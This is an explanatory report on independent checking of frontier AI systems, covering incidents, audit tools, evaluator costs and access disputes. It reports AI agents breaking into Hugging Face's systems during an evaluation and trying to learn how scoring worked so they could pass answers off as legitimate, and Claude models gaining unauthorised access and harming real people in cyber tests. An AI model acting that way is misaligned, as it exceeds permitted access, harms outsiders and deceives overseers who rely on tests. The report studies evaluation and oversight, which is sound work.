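OpenAI's own testing failed much more seriously in July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, as developers commonly do to measure a model's full cyber abilities.

One OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff looked into the alert and decided not to stop the evaluation. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's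 data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the day after. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The victim was the first outsider to discover the problem. OpenAI later admitted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

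OpenAI (2026) then had the security company CrowdStrike help check its account of what the agents had done, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days in total at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to staff. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside team published a 91-page one, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

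The outside team changed the public account of the attack's scale and motive. It found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, not one or two as people had previously thought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the solutions to a test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. An attempt to conceal cheating is more worrying than overeagerness to solve a test, because a developer relies on its tests to learn what a model is like. OpenAI might have noticed this without help, since the transcripts were its own, but its July statement gave the simpler explanation.

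OpenAI also decided what the investigators would look at, which was mostly the week from 7 to 13 July. METR said that the earlier incidents, OpenAI's handling of the affair and its plans to prevent another were out of scope. METR's report therefore couldn't explain why staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June, which is the most important question for judging OpenAI's safety practices. METR took no payment for the work, but that didn't give it control over the questions. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI shortly before the two reports came out, as part of an investigation that may reveal more.

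### Whether companies act on outside findings

The June alert did no good because nobody stopped the test, and an outsider's published finding can be just as ineffective. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, measures how often companies visibly respond to such findings. It draws 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

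The researchers kept 211 findings that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly connected to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found none. They could document an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

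The remaining 14% is best read as a minimum, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as unresponsive. A count of published findings also misses some earlier effects, such as the changes Anthropic made while METR was still drafting its first review. But an insurer or a hospital can rely only on the fixes it knows about, and it usually can't tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem or ignored it.

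The case for paying for an audit is weaker when few findings lead to action. With the inspection game's figures, if only 14% of findings led to action, an audit would be worth buying only for someone who captured at least 2.9% of the benefit, up from 0.4%, however good the auditors were. The Belfer researchers compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggest that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up.

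### Problems that developers found first

Developers do find and disclose serious problems themselves. After searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, when they realised that the first search had missed some. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

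METR discovered none of these incidents, but the fourth was found because Anthropic was preparing evidence for METR. This is a small example of the deterrence effect, in which the prospect of a check improves a self-assessment before the checker finds anything. An evaluator paid per problem it found would have earned nothing for the fourth incident.

Anthropic's August risk report contained other unflattering disclosures. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters) that it hadn't noticed earlier. A company intent on looking safe would be unlikely to volunteer this. Still, Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without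 changing its conclusions. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but hadn't done so.

Outsiders cannot tell from such disclosures how much developers miss or withhold, because the disclosures cover only the problems a developer found and chose to publish.

Outside testing can also do damage. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report and no longer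 gives models internet access by default in such tests.

The institute's test may not have revealed a new flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both. But readers could learn little from a sentence in a long system card about how often such behavior would occur or what it would lead to. The test showed that it could occur in about a fifth of runs under the test's conditions, and that it could hurt strangers.

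Some outside checks add very little. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviews like these can catch bad reasoning, but they probably can't catch a wrong figure.

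A weak check may even do harm by making a developer look more trustworthy than it is. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the field, argues that outside evaluations leave others to prove that AI is dangerous when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are under pressure to look for alarming capabilities in new models, because such findings attract attention from the press and on social media. METR's reviews don't fit that pattern well, since it has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low while criticising the evidence.

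### Facts from the company, judgement from outside

Much of this record supports a cheaper division of labour, in which the developer supplies most of the facts and an outsider interprets them. Developers describe the outsider's role in similar terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists its purposes as confirming safety claims, bringing an independent method and supplementing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls outside evaluations "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes further, proposing that developers work with METR to produce the evidence and share it with the public.

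Several of the most useful outside findings relied on data that developers held. Anthropic collected the survey answers that it later miscounted, and it supplied the figures behind the estimate of 1.97. OpenAI held the transcripts that showed what its agents were trying to do. In each case METR needed time and skilled people, but not a $1.9 million trial.

The arrangement fails when the developer doesn't have the relevant fact or doesn't recognise it. A document review couldn't have shown how Mythos 5 would behave in the British institute's exercise, because somebody had to run the exercise to find out. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems while OpenAI still thought it was a bystander. A developer that supplies the facts also decides how much detail to give. When METR asked how Anthropic had followed up with the five employees who gave worrying answers, it received summaries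 of the conversations. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone to change an answer, but it couldn't rule that out from summaries.

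## Does AI make independent checking cheap as well?

Outsiders who get only summaries from a developer can still question the model directly, and AI systems can now do much of the questioning. This weakens the argument that trusted self-assessment drives out independent checks, which relies on the assumption that only self-assessment gets cheaper. In the earlier example, an audit was worth 1/25 as much to an insurer that trusted the developer's report. If AI also cut the audit's price to 1/25, any audit that was worth buying before would still be worth buying. Some checks have probably become that much cheaper, but others cost more every year.

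### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025 and first tried it on 14 models. Petri does much the same job as the behavioural audits in Anthropic's system cards, but anyone who can pay for access to a model can use Petri to audit it.

A person first writes a seed, a short paragraph describing what to test. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed instructs one AI model, the auditor, to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and to find out whether the model under test will go along with the user's destructive plans.

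In the auditor's opening message, the user has been awake for two days and wants help to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The conversation can last up to 30 turns, and the tested model sees only what the auditor shows it. If the tested model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can rewind the conversation so that only the auditor remembers the attempt. It can then ask for help with a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings.

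The judge model then scores the whole transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing specific messages as evidence. It also scores the audit itself, since auditors sometimes botch a scenario or get stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to drop or repeat failed audits, and to compare models with each other instead of relying on absolute scores.

People still need to read some transcripts to check the judge. Suppose the judge makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. Someone who reads 300 transcripts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. If the mistake occurs only once in 10,000 transcripts, the same chance of finding one requires reading about 30,000 transcripts, which takes 5,000 hours. So a modest amount of reading can show that a judge is broadly reliable, but it can't rule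 out rare failures.

Anthropic's other public tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A person describes the behaviour, and AI agents then work out what it would look like, invent scenarios, play them out and grade them (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and resistance to shutdown. This took 19,200 conversations, but they devised and generated the tests in only a few days.

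### How well AI graders agree with people

Gupta and colleagues graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as they had, with a correlation of 0.86. They had refined the judge's instructions to account for the weaknesses of Claude models, which probably helped it match their rankings.

They also instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, such as flattery, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from normal ones. It could for every habit except self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a habit someone has already described, but it doesn't show that Bloom would find one nobody had thought of.

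The results also depend on which model acts as the auditor. One of the habits was to become increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the model with this habit scored only 1 point higher than the normal model, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. An audit can therefore find no problem because the auditor was bad at provoking the behaviour.

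AI graders do best when the question has a clear answer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), automatic labels matched human reviewers in all 67 cases on whether an AI agent had reached the right answer. On whether the agent had verified its own work, agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But two human annotators agreed with each other no better than that, so there was no reliable human standard for judging the automatic labels.

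### Who else uses these tools

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181 and used auditors and judges from several developers. In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version that incorporates Bloom, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral. Petri is now a major part of the UK AI Security Institute's testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

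Small research teams can now run audits on a scale that would once have needed a large staff. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how training data affects a model's behavior, ran 1,500 Petri audits for each way of editing the data. It also tried audits of only 2 and 10 turns, and suggests that short conversations rarely pressure a model enough to reveal a tendency it learned in training. If so, evaluators who shorten audits to save money may miss such tendencies.

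Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives no price for a full audit, only "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend". *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that Petri used about 717,000 tokens per run, compared with 422,000 for a simpler tool. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.7, a Petri run would cost between $4 and $18, depending on how much of the text the models wrote rather than read.

AI can also check the tests themselves. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checks benchmark tasks for faults at about $0.60 each.

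### Why long agent tests cost more

Petri's auditor simulates the results of any tools, so it can't show whether a model would complete a difficult task. To find out, an evaluator has to let an AI agent attempt the task, which may take hours. At each step, the agent normally sends the model a record of everything it has done so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total the model reads over n steps is proportional to n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost.

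*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program. The third hour accounted for 51% of spending and the first for 18%. Running the whole benchmark cost about $285 with the cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581 with the best, GPT-6 Astra. These are upper estimates because they leave out developers' discounts for rereading the same text.

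Evaluators can't stop runs after an hour, because 42% of successes came later. They also can't save money by asking the agent whether it has finished, because 92% of the agents' claims to have completed a task came in runs that never passed the automatic check.

*EarlyEval* (2026) tries to cut costs by predicting from an agent's early steps whether it will succeed. It preserves a benchmark's ranking of agents. But a safety evaluator often needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and one unexpected late success would matter more than the rankings. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without losing the rankings, but the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

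| Check | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of 500 benchmark tasks for faults | $200 to $400 | *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* |
| One model on 77 tasks of up to three hours | $285 to $30,581 | Li and colleagues |
| One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million | Active Site |

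The falling price of AI gives evaluators only limited help. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that any given ability soon becomes much cheaper to run, but testing new abilities thoroughly and in time may cost millions of dollars a year. An evaluator could wait for the price to fall, but by then anyone who wanted to misuse the ability could afford it too.

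### Work that automation doesn't replace

If an evaluation costs $1 million and AI can do half of the work for a hundredth of the price, the total falls to $505,000. Even if the AI were free, the evaluation would still cost $500,000, because the other half of the work would cost the same as before.

METR still needs people to test how long a task an AI model can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take roughly a day. But the process takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up secure access to an unreleased model, learn its quirks and restart runs when the software breaks. Software flags runs in which the model may have cheated, but several people then review them.

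METR also says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Human experts have to attempt longer tasks first so that METR knows how long they take. If two experts each attempted 50 new 40-hour tasks, they would need 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

Making an audit realistic also takes human work. Models may behave differently when they notice a test, so Anthropic compiled by hand a library of real standing instructions, tools and code for Petri's auditor to use. A developer has plenty of this material, but an outsider may have to ask for it.

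Whether a person or an AI asks the questions, an evaluator that tests a model without its safeguards has to pay for secure computers and trusted staff to keep others from stealing or misusing the model. A person or organisation also has to sign the report and answer for it, because a judge model has no registration or money to lose. California, for example, will be able to remove a negligent auditor from its register. The more the signer stands to lose, the more of the evidence they will want to read before signing.

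### Ten auditors that make the same mistakes

When AI makes audits cheap, an obvious way to improve them is to run several and take the average. This works well only if the auditors make different mistakes. Suppose each of n auditors makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two auditors' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² for the auditors individually, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for what they share. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

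σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If the auditors' errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten audits cuts the variance by 90%. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 0.8 + 0.02, or 0.82, of a single audit's, so ten audits cut it by only 18%, and no number of audits could cut it by more than 20%. If every auditor also rates models one point too safe, averaging leaves that one-point error unchanged.

At a correlation of ρ, n auditors are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten auditors at a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent auditors.

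Measured correlations are lower than 0.8 but still high enough to matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges' choices between pairs of answers against trusted labels. Ten judges built from smaller open models made errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

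Using models from different developers as auditors may therefore help less than one would expect. Errors by leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open ones was only 0.07, but the smaller models made many more errors. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

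AI checks can be even less reliable when the checker and the model it checks come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models got too much credit, especially those from the marking model's developer.

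Published audits often run this risk. *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge of versions of GPT-4.1, so every model in the test came from OpenAI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. Switching to a different type of AI may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places.

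Using several evaluators also gives less protection against a dangerous release when they share errors. In the earlier example, three independent evaluators that each wrongly cleared a dangerous model 20% of the time would all clear it only 0.8% of the time. Suppose instead that a shared blind spot leads all three to the same verdict in 56% of cases and they judge independently in the rest, a correlation of 0.56. All three would then clear the model 11.6% of the time, about fourteen times as often.

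A human reviewer may add more than another AI would, because people and AIs miss different things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a case in which all five AI reviewers noticed that a benchmark's official solution silently left out two samples, an omission the human experts had overlooked. A specialist can also immediately spot a problem that every AI reviewer has missed.

### Auditors that give way

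An AI auditor may also spot a problem but drop the finding when the other side argues against it. Rohit Krishnan simulated this in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, using 150 made-up cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what a company should disclose about a model. In each case, one AI model, the actor, had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the stated policy.

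The actor submitted its case, and an AI auditor privately recorded a first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. In one case, a company wanted to certify a model that had passed overall but done badly for some small-business customers. When the auditor objected, the actor admitted the gap in its evidence but argued that disclosure and later testing would deal with it.

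In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then accepted the decision, with or without caveats, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to treat a polished explanation as evidence cut this to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned disclosure about models, the subject closest to a system card. When the actor couldn't reply, the auditor didn't wrongly accept the decision in any of 25 cases.

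Those 25 cases are too few to show that silence solves the problem. If the true failure rate were 12%, 25 cases would still produce no failures about 4% of the time. Krishnan also chose borderline cases, so 12% isn't an estimate of how often AI auditors give way in ordinary work. He doesn't name the models he used or compare them with human auditors, who also change their minds under pressure.

Krishnan suggests that an auditor that has called a claim unsupported should change its verdict only if it receives new evidence, or if it withdraws the requirement and explains why. He concedes that this rule is very strict, since a good argument about old evidence can legitimately change an auditor's mind. Banning replies altogether would also prevent exchanges like Anthropic's with METR over a draft review, which led to real improvements. Petri avoids part of the problem because its judge reads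 the transcript only after the conversation has ended, so the tested model can't answer the judge's objections.

### Which checks become cheap

AI lowers the cost most for checks on how a publicly available model behaves in conversation, and for reviews of tests and documents that are already public. Free-riding is a much smaller obstacle to these checks. No insurer in the earlier example would pay $1.9 million by itself for a test that saved it $200,000, but any of the twenty would pay $30,581, the highest price in Li and colleagues' tests. Cheaper audits should also make developers' reports more honest, as they do in the inspection game.

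The developer can run the same cheap tools, so the buyer is mostly paying for an outsider to choose the scenarios and report the results. An outside check is worth less if it uses the developer's own model as the judge.

AI does much less to lower the cost of testing an unreleased model, finding out what people can do with a model's help, or setting tasks hard enough for the newest agents. It also can't take responsibility for judging the overall risk acceptable. These checks matter most for catastrophic risk, and they will still need a payer who can spend far more than one insurer would save.

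## Is money or access the tighter limit?

Even a well-funded evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Some people think evaluators mainly lack money. METR said in 2025 that fundraising held back its recruitment, and the AI Assessment Fund's planners wanted developers to pay, partly because donations were too small. Others think developers restrict access so much that more money would make little difference.

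Suppose an evaluator wants to examine ten of a developer's training runs and can afford to examine six, but the developer gives it access to only one. A larger budget wouldn't let it examine more runs unless the developer also granted more access. If the developer gave access to all ten, the evaluator could still examine only six, and money would be the limit. The embedded evaluations that began in late 2026 give some evidence of which limit is tighter in practice, because outsiders had agreed to do the work and the developers had publicly promised them access.

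### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the development of frontier AI. According to Apollo Research, company leaders called for embedded evaluators as the first step. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum also cites statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

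The pledges followed the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may also come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them. An evaluator who could test only released models would miss such problems, even with unlimited money.

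In an open letter of 18 September, the Forum tried to define what the pledges should mean. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except where it would expose customers' data, and to have candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could go straight to the company's board. A developer could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. The signatories also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

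Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also argued that evaluators who work inside a company can see more under stronger security controls. If so, embedding weakens one of the better reasons for limiting access, that confidential material might leak.

METR started work at Anthropic in October, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which is separate from that promise. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise, which was stronger, and worries that the company is backing away from it.

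### What the four organisations get

OpenAI gave each organisation a different job. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second project to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

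Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms for the other two are clearer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes general protocols for disputes and conflicts of interest.

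| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from OpenAI | Terms don't appear to be public | None |
| Computing costs | OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI pays |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Team | Six people | Size unclear |
| Choice of staff | Unclear | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
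| Publication | Two public reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | OpenAI's general protocol for disputes | OpenAI executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived people far more often than released models do, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will get the full report. An insurer or a government that relied on the public report would not learn of the finding. Transluce keeps editorial control over everything else, and will say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

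Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs that would prove it are outside Apollo's agreed access and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was left out, but not whether it was serious.

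### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce's staff take no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides their computing, devices and temporary workspace. METR takes no cash from AI companies either, only free use of their models. Payment terms for Apollo and Goodfire don't appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI pays either of them.

Readers judging an evaluation by Goodfire would need to know more than its fee. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer that large would matter far more to Goodfire's owners than any plausible evaluation fee. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Goodfire might be harsher on OpenAI because of that investment, or gentler because OpenAI might make another offer.

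Transluce and METR, at least, do not depend on OpenAI's money to keep their evaluators working. If donors gave Transluce another $10 million, it could hire more people to study the results, but OpenAI would still decide which models they could see and what they could publish about them.

### The dispute over access

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, even if the employee approaches them.

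Messages and casual conversations matter because an evaluator often doesn't know which document to request. An employee can mention an experiment that never appeared in a report, or a warning that a manager dismissed. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If OpenAI chooses which documents Apollo sees and which people it talks to, Apollo may check that evidence carefully and still miss a problem.

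OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides could be right, since assessors could have much deeper access than before and still have far less than an employee.

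The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, Meinke's counterpart at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the "initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

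Chen's phrase suggests that OpenAI might provide more access later. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the current access is too narrow for Apollo's planned assessment, which covered four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests did not provoke it, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would have revealed any attempt. Records from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim, but they would provide very little evidence about whether the company's other models had attempted subversion while employees were using them.

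Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it had set out to test. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo took part anyway, presumably because limited access was better than none and might lead to more.

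The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI is the clearest evidence that access is the tighter limit. Apollo had planned for six people to work four months each, and OpenAI had promised the computing, but the two organizations then disagreed about what those people could examine. With a larger budget, Apollo could have spent more time on the same part of the same model.

However, this evidence comes from a single developer and from the start of a programme. METR had already got much further at Anthropic, where it saw enough private evidence to dispute the company's account of how fast its research was accelerating. Anthropic restricted what METR could publish more than what it could learn. METR still needed Anthropic's consent for this access, so a richer evaluator could not have bought the same access elsewhere.

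### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even an agreement that grants broad access works poorly if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

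In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had told his managers what he was doing and had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

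Wang, by contrast, said an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI could have found real breaches even if the researchers acted in good faith, particularly if the rules were changing. Without seeing the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was a fair response.

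The letter's argument about other employees doesn't depend on who was right. If people at OpenAI don't know what they may tell an evaluator, their safest choice is to say nothing. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. An approved list of contacts partly does this, because people on it know they have permission. But it gives everyone else a new reason to keep quiet, including anyone who noticed a problem the approved staff missed.

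Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it did not end the relationship. Critics think the access is too limited, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused the limits.

### Too few qualified people

If developers gave evaluators full access, evaluators would soon run out of people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least three areas at each developer: monitoring of the AI agents the company uses internally, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and whether the models are aligned. Covering each area at five developers with a team the size of Apollo's would take 90 people working continuously, and METR has about 35 employees in all.

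METR's fundraising shows that an organization can raise money faster than its staff can spend it on assessments. Suppose each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including office and other expenses. An assessment that takes six people four months would then cost $800,000, and the $71 million that METR raised in 2026 would pay for almost 90 of them. But its 35 employees could form only five full teams at once. Even if they did nothing else, they could complete about 15 assessments a year, so the money would last almost six years.

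METR can use the money to hire, but it competes for staff with the companies it evaluates. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator offers $300,000 a year and a frontier developer offers $1 million. Matching the developer's offer for 90 people would cost an extra $63 million a year, so a staff shortage can turn back into a funding problem. Higher pay would also mostly move the same experts between employers until more people had learned the work.

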